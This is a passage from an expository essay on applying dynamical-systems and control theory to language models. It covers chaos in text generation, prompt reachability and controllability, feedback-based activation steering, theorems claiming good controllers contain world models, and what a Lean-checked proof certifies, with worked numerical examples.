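The jumps have a simpler explanation. The program feeds tokens back into the model, and two tokens are either the same or different. As long as two runs have chosen the same tokens, the difference between their prompts reaches each new token through the same limited number of layers, however long the text has become, so it can't keep multiplying from one token to the next. When that difference changes a close choice between two tokens, the model continues two different texts from then on. This sensitivity is real and matters to anyone who wants reproducible answers, but it isn't the exponential growth of arbitrarily small differences that defines chaos.

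Repeating the experiment with smaller and smaller changes would separate the two accounts. If $\lambda$ were 0.1 per token, a change ten times smaller would take about 23 more tokens to grow to the same size. If tipped decisions are responsible, a small enough change would alter no token in the answer, and the runs would never diverge. Farid, who cites *Chaos in reason*, still lists the Lyapunov exponent of text generation as unmeasured.

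Chaos in the strict sense is possible in a modified system. Farid describes work by Timothy Jones, who fed back an average of all the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities, instead of a single token. Small differences can then pass from each step to the next, and Jones found both cycles and chaos. Ordinary chatbots don't generate text this way, so applying his result to them would require the disputed bridge premise that the discreteness of tokens makes no difference.

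## Reachability and controllability

An attractor is where a system ends up if left alone, while control theory studies where it can be steered. The theory's basic terms are easiest to define for a system with two variables.

Take a cart on a straight track, with position $p$ and velocity $v$. Once per second the driver chooses a push $u$, the control input, and the cart moves according to

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + u_t .$$

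A state is reachable from a starting state if some sequence of inputs leads there, and the reachable set consists of all such states. Suppose the cart starts at rest at position 0. After one push it is still at position 0, with velocity $u_0$. After two pushes it is at position $u_0$ with velocity $u_0 + u_1$. To get to position 5 with velocity 1, the driver pushes 5 and then −4. A system is controllable if inputs can take it from any state to any other. The cart is controllable because two pushes are enough to do this.

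The reachable set depends on the allowed inputs and the available time. If no push may exceed 1 in either direction, the cart can't reach position 5 with velocity 1 in three steps, but it can in four, with pushes of 1, 1, 0 and −1.

Now take two quantities that receive the same input:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + u_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = 0.5\,y_t + u_t .$$

The difference $x - y$ halves at every step whatever the input, so no sequence of inputs can steer this system from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$, and it is not controllable. For a linear system, we can check controllability in advance by writing the system as $s_{t+1} = A s_t + B u_t$. With two variables and one input, it is controllable exactly when the vectors $B$ and $AB$ point along different lines. These vectors are $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$ for the cart, which is therefore controllable, and $(1, 1)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for the other system, which lie along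 the same line.

Stability is a separate property, meaning that deviations die out. The system of $x$ and $y$ is stable because both return to zero after a disturbance without any input, even though the system is not fully controllable. The cart is controllable but not stable, since a single nudge leaves it rolling forever. A driver can stabilize it with feedback, choosing each push from the measured state. The rule $u = -p - 2v$ brings the cart to rest at position 0 within two steps from any state. Under the similar rule $u = -p - v$, a cart released at position 5 swings between 5 and −5 forever. Controllability guarantees that suitable inputs exist, but not that a particular rule will produce them.

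### The prompt as control input

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) applies these definitions to language models. The state is the whole text so far. Part of that text is imposed, meaning the person steering can't change it, such as the opening of an encyclopedia article. The control input is a prompt placed before the imposed text. An output is reachable if some prompt makes the model write it next, and text the person types doesn't count as output. The model always produces the most likely token, so each prompt leads to exactly one output.

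By analogy with the cart, a model would be controllable if every string were reachable from every imposed text. No model is controllable if prompt length is limited. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, point out that a deterministic model can't have more reachable outputs than inputs. With a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens, there are about 65,000 times as many strings of eleven tokens as prompts of up to ten, so those prompts can produce at most about one in 65,000 of the strings. This theorem applies to real trained models, and its only idealization is that the model chooses each token deterministically. But nearly all of those strings are gibberish, so we can infer little from the theorem about whether a prompt can produce a particular sensible sentence.

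Bhargava and colleagues therefore propose a statistical measure. Given a data set of imposed texts and target outputs, a model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable if prompts of at most $k$ tokens can reach all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of the targets.

### A theorem about one attention head

Their theorem concerns a single attention head, which receives some vectors from the imposed text and $k$ vectors from the prompt. Its output at each imposed position is a weighted average, the sum of a part from the imposed text and a part from the prompt. To match a target exactly, the prompt's part has to cancel everything in the imposed text's part that points away from the target. The theorem gives an upper bound on how much the prompt can cancel.

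The limit depends on the largest singular values of the head's query, key and value matrices, $\sigma_q$, $\sigma_k$ and $\sigma_v$. A matrix's largest singular value is the most by which it can stretch a vector. Let $M_u$ and $M_x$ be the greatest lengths of a prompt vector and an imposed vector, and $d$ the dimension of the keys. Let $r_i$ be the length of the part of the output at position $i$, with no prompt, that is perpendicular to the target. No prompt of $k$ vectors can reach the target if, at any position,

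$$r_i > k\,\frac{e^{\alpha}}{g_i}\,\sigma_v M_u, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sigma_q \sigma_k M_u M_x}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $g_i$ is the sum of the attention weights on the imposed text before normalization.

Suppose the vectors have two components, all three matrices are the identity, and the only imposed vector is $(1, 0)$. Prompt vectors may have length up to 0.5, and the target is $(0, 0.1)$. Without a prompt the output is $(1, 0)$, so $r = 1$. The right-hand side is $0.351k$, so the theorem rules out prompts of one or two vectors. A direct calculation shows that six vectors are enough but three, four and five are not, so a target can pass the theorem's test and still be unreachable.

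Anyone can apply the bound to a trained head by computing the head's singular values, but Bhargava and colleagues call extending it to a full model, with many layers and nonlinear steps between them, an open problem. The theorem holds the imposed vectors fixed. In a full model they are fixed only at the first layer, because attention there mixes the prompt into the vectors at the imposed positions before they reach the second layer. The theorem also concerns reaching an exact output vector, while a model writes a given token whenever that token has the highest logit, and many different vectors can produce that result. An output that is impossible for one head may therefore be easy for the model that contains it.

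### Experiments on whole models

The experiments in *What's the Magic Word?* searched by computer for prompts of at most ten tokens that made a target token the model's most likely next token. The imposed texts were 8 to 32 tokens long and came from Wikipedia articles. The table gives the share of target tokens for which the search found such a prompt.

| Target | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
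|---|---|---|---|
| The token that actually came next in the article | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the 75 tokens with the highest probability | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A token drawn at random from the vocabulary | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

Each successful search is a proof by example about a complete trained network and needs no bridge premise. A failed search doesn't show that no prompt would work, so the percentages are lower bounds, and they apply to a single output token. The figures in the second row come from only 25 texts for the smaller models and 10 for Falcon-40b. Even so, a prompt of four tokens or fewer sometimes turned one of the least likely tokens into the most likely. A model may therefore write a token in one context even if that token has a low probability in another.

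*When control meets large language models*, a survey from 2026, presents such prompts as a lower bound on the reachable set and the theorem as an upper bound for self-attention. These bounds apply to different sets, because the search is about tokens that a whole model writes and the theorem is about vectors that one attention head outputs. Pairing them could therefore wrongly suggest that the true answer lies between them, and tightening either bound would not bring them together. The experiments support the claim that short prompts have great influence over the next token in these three models. The theorem supports claims that a particular head can't produce a particular vector, but neither result shows that there is text a whole model can't write.

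Reachability also doesn't measure how often a model produces an output. There are about $10^{48}$ prompts of ten tokens, and an output is reachable if even one of them produces it. The existence of that prompt matters when an attacker is looking for it, but the chance that ordinary customers will get the output by accident depends on the share of ordinary prompts that produce it.

### Estimating reachable sets by sampling

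The method in *GenCtrl* is closer to this second concern. The user chooses a distribution of conversation openings, a distribution of inputs, and a measure of the output, such as a classifier's formality score between 0 and 1, then divides the scale into $N$ bins. For a given opening, the program draws $m$ inputs at random, runs the conversation for a set number of turns with each, and records the scores. The estimated reachable set is every score within a tolerance $\gamma$ of a recorded one.

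The guarantee follows from a short calculation. If a bin has a probability of at least $p$, all $m$ draws miss it with a probability of at most $(1-p)^m$. The chance of missing at least one such bin is then at most $N(1-p)^m$. To keep this below $\delta$, one needs

$$m \;\geq\; \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p)} ,$$

and at least as many draws as bins. Cheng and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.1$ and $p = \delta = 0.05$. For formality that gives ten bins and 104 conversations. They checked the bound on Gemma3-4B by treating 10,000 sampled responses as the truth and repeating the estimate 200 times. The guarantee held more often than the required 95%, and about 40 conversations would have been enough.

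The calculation assumes independent draws and a finite number of bins, but nothing about the network. Its weak point is the size of $p$, because an output that turns up once in a thousand draws has a 90% chance of not appearing in 104 conversations. Cheng and colleagues write that a target outside the estimate is unreachable with probability at least $1-\delta$, but the theorem supports only the weaker claim that fewer than 5% of draws land there. Lowering $p$ to one in a million would take 5.3 million conversations per opening.

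In a worked example on toxicity, with eight bins and $p = 0.001$, Cheng and colleagues call for 2,204 samples, but the sample-size formula gives 5,073. The smaller number appears to come from mixing base-10 and natural logarithms. With 2,204 samples, the bound on the chance of missing a bin is 88% instead of 5%, so anyone who copied the number would have almost no guarantee. The error doesn't affect the theorem.

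To estimate controllability, the program repeats this process for many random openings and keeps only the values it reached from every one. With the experiments' settings, this takes roughly 60 openings with 200 conversations each. If a value were reachable from fewer than 90% of openings, the chance of reaching it from all 60 would be under 0.2%, so any value the program keeps is very probably reachable from at least 90% of openings.

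A small estimated set does not reliably show that the true set is small, so it is weaker evidence than a large one. Because a single failure removes a value from the estimate, a value that 95% of openings can reach has only a 5% chance of remaining after 60 openings. A footnote in *GenCtrl* rules out false negatives, which is correct with high confidence for values that every opening readily reaches, but not for values that only 90% of openings readily reach.

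The experiments covered three small language models. In the formality task, the input was one fixed sentence requesting a story with a given formality. The program chose the formality value at random and, after each answer, gave the model feedback on how far off it was. The following table shows how much of the requested range was in the estimated controllable set after five turns, in the version where the first message also contained five examples.

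| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A story with a given formality | Part | All | All |
| A sentence with a given average word length | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| An odd or even number, as requested | Part | All | Part |

Without the examples, none of the three covered the full range of formality in five turns. Larger Qwen3 models covered more of it, but even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. Scores independent of the request would miss by 0.33.

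Cheng and colleagues conclude that controllability is fragile and depends on the model and the task. Their data support this for the wordings they used. They also state that the requested formality levels are reachable with some input, so SmolLM3's gap means that this template didn't reach those levels reliably, not that no prompt would. They note that their guarantees "do not transfer" to a different distribution of inputs or openings, or to a different measure.

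The results also show that a model can count as controllable even when users cannot reliably get the output they request. Two image generators, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced every level of color saturation in response to some request, which makes them controllable, but the correlation between requested and delivered saturation was below 0.1.

The conversations also did not reliably settle down. Cheng and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for a story that was 96.31% formal, and its scores in one conversation were 99.72, 99.64, 99.62 and 99.64. Each time the program replied that the answer was too formal, the model slightly reworded a sentence that began "Kindly proceed to the designated location", until it repeated an earlier wording. The cart with the rule $u = -p - v$ fails in a similar way, by reacting to every error without removing it. The estimate still counts this target as reached, because all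 these scores are within the tolerance of 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

The theorem about an attention head holds for every possible prompt but describes only a small component of a model. The sampling guarantee covers the whole system, including any software around the model, but only for inputs like those in the sample. Its bridge premise is that users will write prompts like those in the tester's distribution. If a company tests its chatbot with polite requests and then opens it to the public, the guarantee no longer holds, even if the model's weights haven't changed.

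### Steering hidden states by feedback

A prompt is one possible control input. In activation steering, an engineer adds a vector to the model's hidden states while it runs. This vector is often the difference between the average hidden states for two sets of prompts, such as toxic and harmless ones.

Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, argue for steering models with feedback. They reason that retraining can't prepare a model for every situation in which people will use it, whereas a controller can measure what the model is doing and correct it on the spot. They point out that engineers learned to control jet engines and chemical reactors without being able to describe them fully. But a guarantee for such a machine still requires some limit on how far it departs from the engineers' simplified model, and a guarantee for steering requires a similar limit for the language model.

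Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treat the layers of a network as time steps. The error at a layer is the difference between the average hidden state for the desired prompts and the average for the prompts being steered. With a single number in place of the vectors, their equation for the error is

$$e_{k+1} = a\,(e_k - u_k) + w ,$$

where $a$ describes how a layer passes on a small change, $u_k$ is the correction and $w$ is a disturbance. Ordinary steering applies a correction proportional to the error, $u_k = K e_k$. If $a = 0.9$ and $w = 0.1$, the error settles at 1 without steering and at 0.18 with $K = 0.5$, but never at zero. Adding a term for the accumulated past error removes the remainder, at the price of overshooting, and a third term that reacts to the error's rate of change dampens the overshoot. Engineers have used this combination,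 called PID control, for about a century.

The stability proof has two conditions that trained networks may not meet. One is that, with the proportional correction, every layer must shrink the error. Farid found that the six layers of Pythia-70M together magnify a small change about a thousandfold in the most sensitive direction, which implies that at least one layer magnifies some change by a factor of 3.2 or more. To bring that factor below 1, $K$ would have to lie between about 0.7 and 1.3, unless averaging over prompts reduces the layer's magnification.

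The other condition concerns $w$, which Nguyen and colleagues use for the differences between prompts. For the equation to be exact, $w$ must also include whatever the linear approximation misses. That part depends on the error and on the correction, but they treat $w$ in the proof as coming from outside the system. They have therefore proved that a linear system with a bounded disturbance is stable. Applying this result to the trained network requires the further assumption that the network behaves like such a system.

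They tested it on a randomly initialized network with 150 layers and on the trained model Qwen2.5-3B, and reported the predicted pattern of a persistent error, an overshoot and a damped overshoot. Steering also reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to 0.5% in Gemma2-2B and from 5.8% to 0.7% in Llama3-8B. But the theory describes an average over prompts, and the average error can be zero even when individual prompts have large errors in opposite directions.

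In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) object that this PID method calculates its corrections in advance, so it doesn't react to the current text. Their method measures the current hidden state at every layer and scales the correction to the remaining error. To design the controller, they approximate each layer with a linear function around the average hidden state for desirable prompts.

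Their theorem is about the original nonlinear network. It bounds the error at each layer by the starting error, passed through the linear approximation, plus a contribution from every earlier layer. That contribution includes a term $\tfrac{L}{2}\|e\|^2$, where $L$ limits how sharply the layer curves away from its linear approximation. A simplified version with one number shows the effect:

$$|e_{k+1}| \;\leq\; a\,|e_k| + \tfrac{L}{2}\,e_k^2 .$$

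With $a = 0.5$ and $L = 1$, an error bound that starts at 0.5 shrinks to 0.375 and then to 0.26, but one that starts at 1.2 grows to 1.32 and then to 1.53. The linear approximation, which sets $L = 0$, would imply recovery from any starting error. For the real network, recovery is guaranteed only when the starting error is small enough, and how small depends on $L$.

Nobody knows $L$ exactly for a trained model. Skifstad and colleagues estimated it for Gemma-2-2B from the largest value in a sample of runs, and the bound then held at every layer in ten runs. A prompt outside the sample could produce a larger value, so the guarantee depends on a measured premise, as it does in *GenCtrl*. They also use the same controller for all prompts, arguing that a layer's linear approximations are similar across prompts. On their scale, where 1 means full agreement, the similarity reached about 0.8 in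 the early and late layers but only around 0.5 in the middle ones, even for prompts on the same topic.

The bound applies to the strength of one direction in the hidden states, so it is relevant to toxicity or truthfulness only if that strength measures them. Test results supported this assumption. Steering reduced toxic continuations from 5.1% to 0.1% in Llama-3-8B and raised a score for truthful and informative answers from 55 to 85 in Qwen2.5-32B. But the truthfulness steering also lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 83% to 75%. The theorem doesn't limit such side effects, because they can occur in directions that the controller doesn't track.

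The theorem covers one pass through the layers, which yields one token. Skifstad and colleagues apply the controller again for each new token but design it without accounting for the generation loop. A guarantee for a whole answer would have to cover how each chosen token affects later hidden states.

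## Theorems that a good controller must contain a model

Several theorems in control theory seem to prove that every good controller contains a model of the thing it controls, and writers on AI cite them to argue that language models, since they perform so well, must contain models of the world. But each theorem defines "model" differently, and one definition is so weak that a device that always does the same thing can satisfy it.

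### The good regulator theorem

The weakest definition comes from the most famous theorem, which Conant and Ashby (1970) published under the title *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. In their set-up, events in a system occur with fixed probabilities. A regulator responds to each event, and the event and the response together determine an outcome $z$. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible:

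$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z) .$$

Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the outcomes become more varied.

Suppose the regulator controls the temperature of a greenhouse, and cold, mild and hot weather are equally common. The table gives the resulting temperature in degrees.

| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Mild | 30 | 20 | 10 |
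| Hot | 40 | 30 | 20 |

A regulator that does nothing leaves the temperature at 10, 20 and 30 degrees equally often, which is an entropy of 1.58 bits. The only rule that reduces the entropy to zero is to heat in cold weather, do nothing in mild weather and cool in hot weather, which gives 20 degrees every time.

The main step in the proof is that an optimal regulator always produces the same outcome for the same event. If the greenhouse regulator tossed a coin in cold weather to decide whether to heat, the temperature would be 20 degrees five times out of six and 10 degrees otherwise, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. Moving probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one always lowers the entropy, so this regulator can't be optimal. A regulator can still be optimal if it chooses randomly between responses that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby call such a regulator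 unnecessarily complex. The simplest optimal regulators always respond to the same event in the same way, so their response is a function of the event, $r = h(s)$. Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model because this function exists.

In the greenhouse, $h$ is one-to-one, so anyone who sees the response can infer the weather, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. If the cooler were replaced with insulated shutters that kept the greenhouse at 20 degrees in any weather, a regulator that always closed the shutters would be optimal, and no regulator would be simpler in Conant and Ashby's sense. Its response would be a constant function of the weather, so by their definition it would be a model of the weather, although it would work just as well without a thermometer. Low entropy also doesn't mean that the regulator does what anyone wants, since the temperature would have zero entropy if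 a furnace held the greenhouse at 60 degrees all year.

Conant and Ashby concede that one could seemingly make almost any assertion true "simply by adjusting the definitions", and that some equally successful regulators aren't models. But they conclude that their theorem makes model-making compulsory, and that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment to regulate successfully and efficiently. People who speak of the brain's models usually mean something that can predict what will happen next. The function $h$ contains no information about what weather comes next, or about how warm the greenhouse would get if the heater broke.

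### The internal model principle

In 1976, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a theorem involving a more substantial kind of model. They considered linear systems with fixed parameters, in which a known type of rule generates the disturbances and the targets. The controller must eliminate the error in the long run, even if the system's parameters change slightly. They proved that such a controller must use feedback and contain a copy of the rule that generates the disturbances and targets.

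Let $y$ be the greenhouse's deviation from its target temperature, and let the sun add a constant $w = 1$ every hour:

$$y_{t+1} = 0.5\,y_t + u_t + w .$$

As in PID steering, a correction proportional to the error leaves some error behind, and adding a term for the accumulated error removes it. With $u = -0.4y - 0.2z$, where $z$ is the running total of past deviations, the deviation goes to zero and $z$ settles at 5. From then on $z_{t+1} = z_t$, the same rule that the constant sunshine follows, and this copy of the rule is the internal model.

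If the sunshine instead increases by 0.1 every hour, the controller stays half a degree behind. To remove that error, it would need a second running total, which would copy the rule of steady increase. A grower might not care about half a degree, but the theorem covers only controllers whose error goes to zero.

The internal model also omits the greenhouse, including its factor of 0.5, and describes only the sunshine. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) gives a version of the theorem that does not require linearity. It still requires perfect tracking, and it assumes that outside signals drive the controller only when there is an error. Wonham compares the outside world to an orchestra and the controlled system to a passive audience, and writes that the principle represents only a primitive "intelligence". *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*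 (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a controller can be interpreted as a simplistic Bayesian reasoner, one whose beliefs keep pace with the outside world but which learns nothing from observations.

*Business World Model* (2026) nevertheless calls the principle very close to the modern idea of a predictive model that guides an agent's actions. In the greenhouse, the model is a single stored number. A chatbot writing an essay has no target signal it must follow with zero error, so the principle doesn't apply to it.

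### Wentworth's repair

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) objects that Conant and Ashby's regulator observes the system's state directly, so it could count as a model just by copying that state as its response. Wentworth instead gives the regulator imperfect data, then asks when it would have to build an internal model.

In the repaired version, information arrives in two rounds. After the first, the regulator stores a memory and loses the original data. The second round determines which decision it faces. Suppose the regulator reads a barometer in the morning and writes a note. In the afternoon, somebody offers it a ticket that pays a dollar if tomorrow is hot. It should buy if the probability of heat is greater than the price in dollars. If the price is always 50 cents, the note only has to record whether the probability is above one half. If any price is possible,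 the note must distinguish a probability of 60% from one of 70%, because the right decision differs at 65 cents. The shortest note that always leads to the right decision is therefore equivalent to the probability itself.

Wentworth considers a regulator that decides optimally, stores as little information as possible, and faces a set of later decisions rich enough to distinguish every pair of different beliefs. The proof shows that this regulator's memory is equivalent to the Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over the system's states given the first round of data. The posterior is a model in a meaningful sense, and the proof explains why the regulator needs it.

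In a review below Wentworth's post, one reader took the result to show that neural networks trained on very complex tasks will build and use internal models of their environments. The theorem's setup can be mapped onto training, with the training data as the first round, the weights as the memory, and the prompt as the information that determines the decision. But training doesn't produce optimal decisions, and nothing forces the weights to store the minimum, so a network with spare capacity can memorize individual answers. Wentworth's proof assumes optimal decisions and minimal memory, and gives no bound for a regulator that only comes close to either. The comparison is weaker within a single conversation, because a transformer can attend to all the earlier text in its context window and doesn't have to compress it.

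### Recovering a model from behavior

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) also rejects the good regulator theorem as evidence of a model, because the regulator's response may be constant. Its own theorem is about an environment's transition probabilities, where $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of these probabilities with bounded error.

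The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the state completely, the probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent itself is deterministic. It receives goals such as reaching a state immediately, at the next step or eventually, and a goal may consist of up to $n$ of these in sequence, a number called its depth. A goal may also offer alternatives, so that achieving any one of them is enough. The agent is competent if, for every goal $\psi$ of depth at most $n$,

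$$P(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \;\geq\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi) ,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all possible policies. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and $\delta = 0.25$, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such an agent with different goals can work out the transition probabilities from its choices, with an error of at most

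$$\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ and a depth of 50, the error for a transition with probability 0.5 is at most 0.11. Reducing this bound to 0.01 would take a depth of about 5,600. For a transition with probability 0.001, the bound at depth 50 is 0.0067, nearly seven times the probability. An agent could therefore be competent and still badly misjudge rare accidents.

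The procedure for recovering the probabilities uses either-or goals. Suppose a robot's attempt to open a stiff door succeeds with probability 0.3. The robot can meet its goal by pressing a red button and then succeeding in at most $r$ of ten attempts, or by pressing a green button and then succeeding in more than $r$ of ten. It can't change the door's behavior, so it should choose the likelier alternative, and the button it presses reveals its choice. At $r = 2$, the red alternative has a 38% chance and the green one 62%. At $r = 3$, red has 65% and green 35%. An optimal robot therefore switches from green to red at $r = 3$, so an observer can conclude that the door opens with a probability between about 0.26 and 0.36. If the robot only has to do half as well as the best policy, it may switch anywhere from $r = 2$ to $r = 4$, and the estimate is less precise.

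The robot "contains" the door's probability in the sense that an observer can calculate it from the robot's choices. The robot needn't store the number 0.3 explicitly. Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't show whether the agent uses the model to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense.

Not every kind of success requires a model. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, even perfect choices reveal nothing useful about the transition probabilities. Such an agent might still have a model, but its success doesn't prove that it does.

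### The argument about language models

The common argument is that language models contain world models because they perform well, and whatever performs well contains a model of its world. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which is about agents built on language models, comes close to asserting the second premise when it cites Richens and colleagues as having proved that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents, without mentioning the proof's conditions on the environment.

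The second premise is plausible partly because both "performs well" and "model" have several meanings:

| Theorem | What counts as performing well | What counts as a model |
|---|---|---|
| Good regulator theorem | The lowest possible entropy of outcomes, with no needless randomness | A response that is a function of the system's state |
| Internal model principle | Zero error in the long run, even after small changes to the system | A copy of the rule behind the outside signals |
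| Wentworth's repair | Optimal decisions with the smallest possible memory | A memory equivalent to the posterior |
| Theorem on general agents | Close to the best possible success rate on every goal up to depth $n$ | Transition probabilities that one can calculate from the agent's choices |

In each row, the third column follows from the second. The theorems don't support the common argument that a language model with good benchmark scores has a rich picture of the world, because those scores don't meet any of the standards in the second column and the conclusion is stronger than any in the third.

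The theorem on general agents comes closest, but checking its conditions against a deployed chatbot requires deciding what the states and actions are, which is the measurement premise again. *From Tokens to States* (2026) takes the state to be the text so far and the action to be the next token. This meets the condition that the agent sees the whole state, but not the condition that every state is reachable from every other, because a growing text never returns to an earlier one. Even if the theorem applied, the world model would contain only the fact that chosen tokens are added to the text.

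If the environment is instead the company where the chatbot works, a world model would be interesting, but more of the conditions fail. The chatbot sees only part of the company, the company's staff and software change, and some of the chatbot's actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. The only condition on the environment that clearly holds is that there are at least two actions. The theorem also requires a deterministic agent, but deployed chatbots usually choose their tokens at random.

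Nobody has shown that a deployed chatbot meets the competence condition either. METR's time horizons are based on average success over a collection of tasks, while the theorem requires a minimum level of success, relative to the best possible policy, on every goal up to a given depth. Ordinary benchmarks don't include goals such as making at most three out of ten attempts succeed. The proof needs only a small set of $n$ such goals, so a researcher could test a chatbot on them in a simulated environment. But a positive result would show only that the chatbot has a model of the simulation.

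### Replies in defense of the inference

Defenders can point out that an agent may not need to meet all these conditions. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the competence condition for any $\delta$ below 1. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank at about the theorem's rate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is good evidence that average competence can be enough, though it comes from a small environment that met all the other conditions.

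*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that act randomly and don't see the full state, which removes two of the other conditions. For random agents, the proof requires $\delta$ below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the red and green buttons already does at least half as well as the best policy without knowing anything about the door. A success rate of 50%, the level that defines METR's main horizon, would therefore be too low for the proof to apply unless even the best policy sometimes failed.

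The extension to partly hidden environments depends on whether the goals concern the world itself or only what the agent observes. If the goal is to open the door, a robot that can't tell whether the door has opened must still know the probability that it opens to choose the right button. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concern only observations, an optimal agent may not need to know the underlying world. This is a serious limitation for chatbots, because developers often train and grade them on what a grader can observe. Cifuentes also notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false, because the policy in the proof moves at random until it reaches the right state.

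Richens also co-wrote a paper with a more modest claim. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) requires competence on most tasks, not all, and proves that the agent's policy then encodes a partial model, limited to actions that reliably do what the agent intends. Suppose the agent is deterministic, handles tasks of depth 50, and falls more than 10 percentage points short of the best policy on at most 5% of them. The paper's bound then gives a less than 3% chance that the model's error for such an action is 0.18 or more.

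This condition is much closer to what benchmarks measure, but the proof assumes that failures on different tasks are independent. A chatbot that misunderstands how a door works will probably fail on many tasks that involve the door. The bound could then be far too optimistic for the parts of the world that the chatbot understands least.

Khetarpal and colleagues also had a language model predict the results of moving blocks on a simulated table. With three blocks, a search that considered every action found no reward within its budget of four simulations. A search limited to suitable actions needed 2.75 simulations on average to find one. Both searches used a language model's predictions, so the difference shows the benefit of considering fewer actions. The comparison doesn't test whether competent agents contain models, because the experimenters asked for the predictions directly instead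 of recovering them from an agent's choices.

Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025) defend the older theorem in *A “Good” Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, arguing that a one-to-one mapping between regulator and system can serve as a compressed world model. This fits the greenhouse with a cooler, but the shutters show that the theorem doesn't guarantee such a mapping. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model, but prove that an observer can always interpret an agent that succeeds at regulation as having one. This version covers far more systems, but because this interpretation is always possible, saying that a successful chatbot has a model in this sense adds nothing to saying that it succeeds.

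### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also look for world models directly, without assuming that the chatbot is competent. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) define a language model as containing a world model if a researcher can recover a relevant property of the world from its hidden states and those states causally contribute to its predictions.

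They placed the names of fruits on a grid, such as a four-by-four one, and gave the model a list of the fruits that a random walk passed through. They did not show it the grid. After a few examples of moving two steps to the right, the model had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a new fruit. Earlier work by Lepori and colleagues had found that models fail at this task.

Matsutani and colleagues trained a probe, a linear function, to turn the hidden state for each fruit into a few coordinates, usually two. The coordinates predicted which fruits were neighbors much better than chance. A probe trained on random vectors did no better than chance, so the information came from the network. Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters contained a map of the grid, and the map was about equally easy to recover whether or not the models could do the task.

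The models got better at the task when the prompt also contained solved examples from other grids with the fruits in different places. The map became no more accurate, but it moved to different directions in the hidden-state space. To test whether the models were using the map, Matsutani and colleagues erased the directions that carried it and, for comparison, erased random directions. Erasing the map did more damage than erasing random directions, and the difference was larger when the prompt contained solved examples. This is causal evidence that the models were then relying on the map more. The comparison doesn't rule out that erasing other task-relevant directions would have had a similar effect.

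This is better evidence for world models in language models than any of the theorems provide, although it concerns small artificial worlds. It also weakens the common inference that a language model with a world model will cope with new tasks in that world. Without the solved examples, the Qwen3 models had an accurate map of the grid but did worse at finding the fruit two steps to the right.

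## What a machine-checked proof certifies

Anyone who doubts one of the theorems about agents and world models has to check its proof for mistakes. A proof assistant such as Lean can do this checking by computer, which makes the theorem about as certain as a mathematical result can be. Writers then cite the checked proof to support claims about AI systems, but how much it supports them depends on exactly what the computer checked.

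### Definitions, statements and proof terms

A Lean file contains definitions, formal statements that use them, and a proof of each statement. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, called a proof term. A proof of "for every $x$, $P(x)$" is a function that takes any $x$ and returns a proof of $P(x)$. A proof of "there is an $x$ such that $P(x)$" is a pair of a particular $x$ and a proof that $P$ holds for it. The computer checks a proof by confirming that the proof term has the right type, much as a compiler rejects a program that multiplies a number by a word.

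Lean checks proofs with its kernel, which *What is the kernel?* describes as the minimum machinery for building and checking expressions in Lean's logic. Few people write proof terms by hand. They use tactics, programs that search for a proof and produce a term, or they ask a language model to write the proof. According to the Lean manual, bugs in tactics don't threaten soundness, because the kernel checks every term a tactic produces. This design follows the de Bruijn criterion, which requires that people be able to believe a proof by trusting only a small checker, however the proof was found. A language model's failed attempts therefore don't make the proof it eventually finds less reliable.

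The kernel can't check whether a definition means what its name suggests. The following lines, in the style of Lean, prove that every chatbot is safe:

```lean
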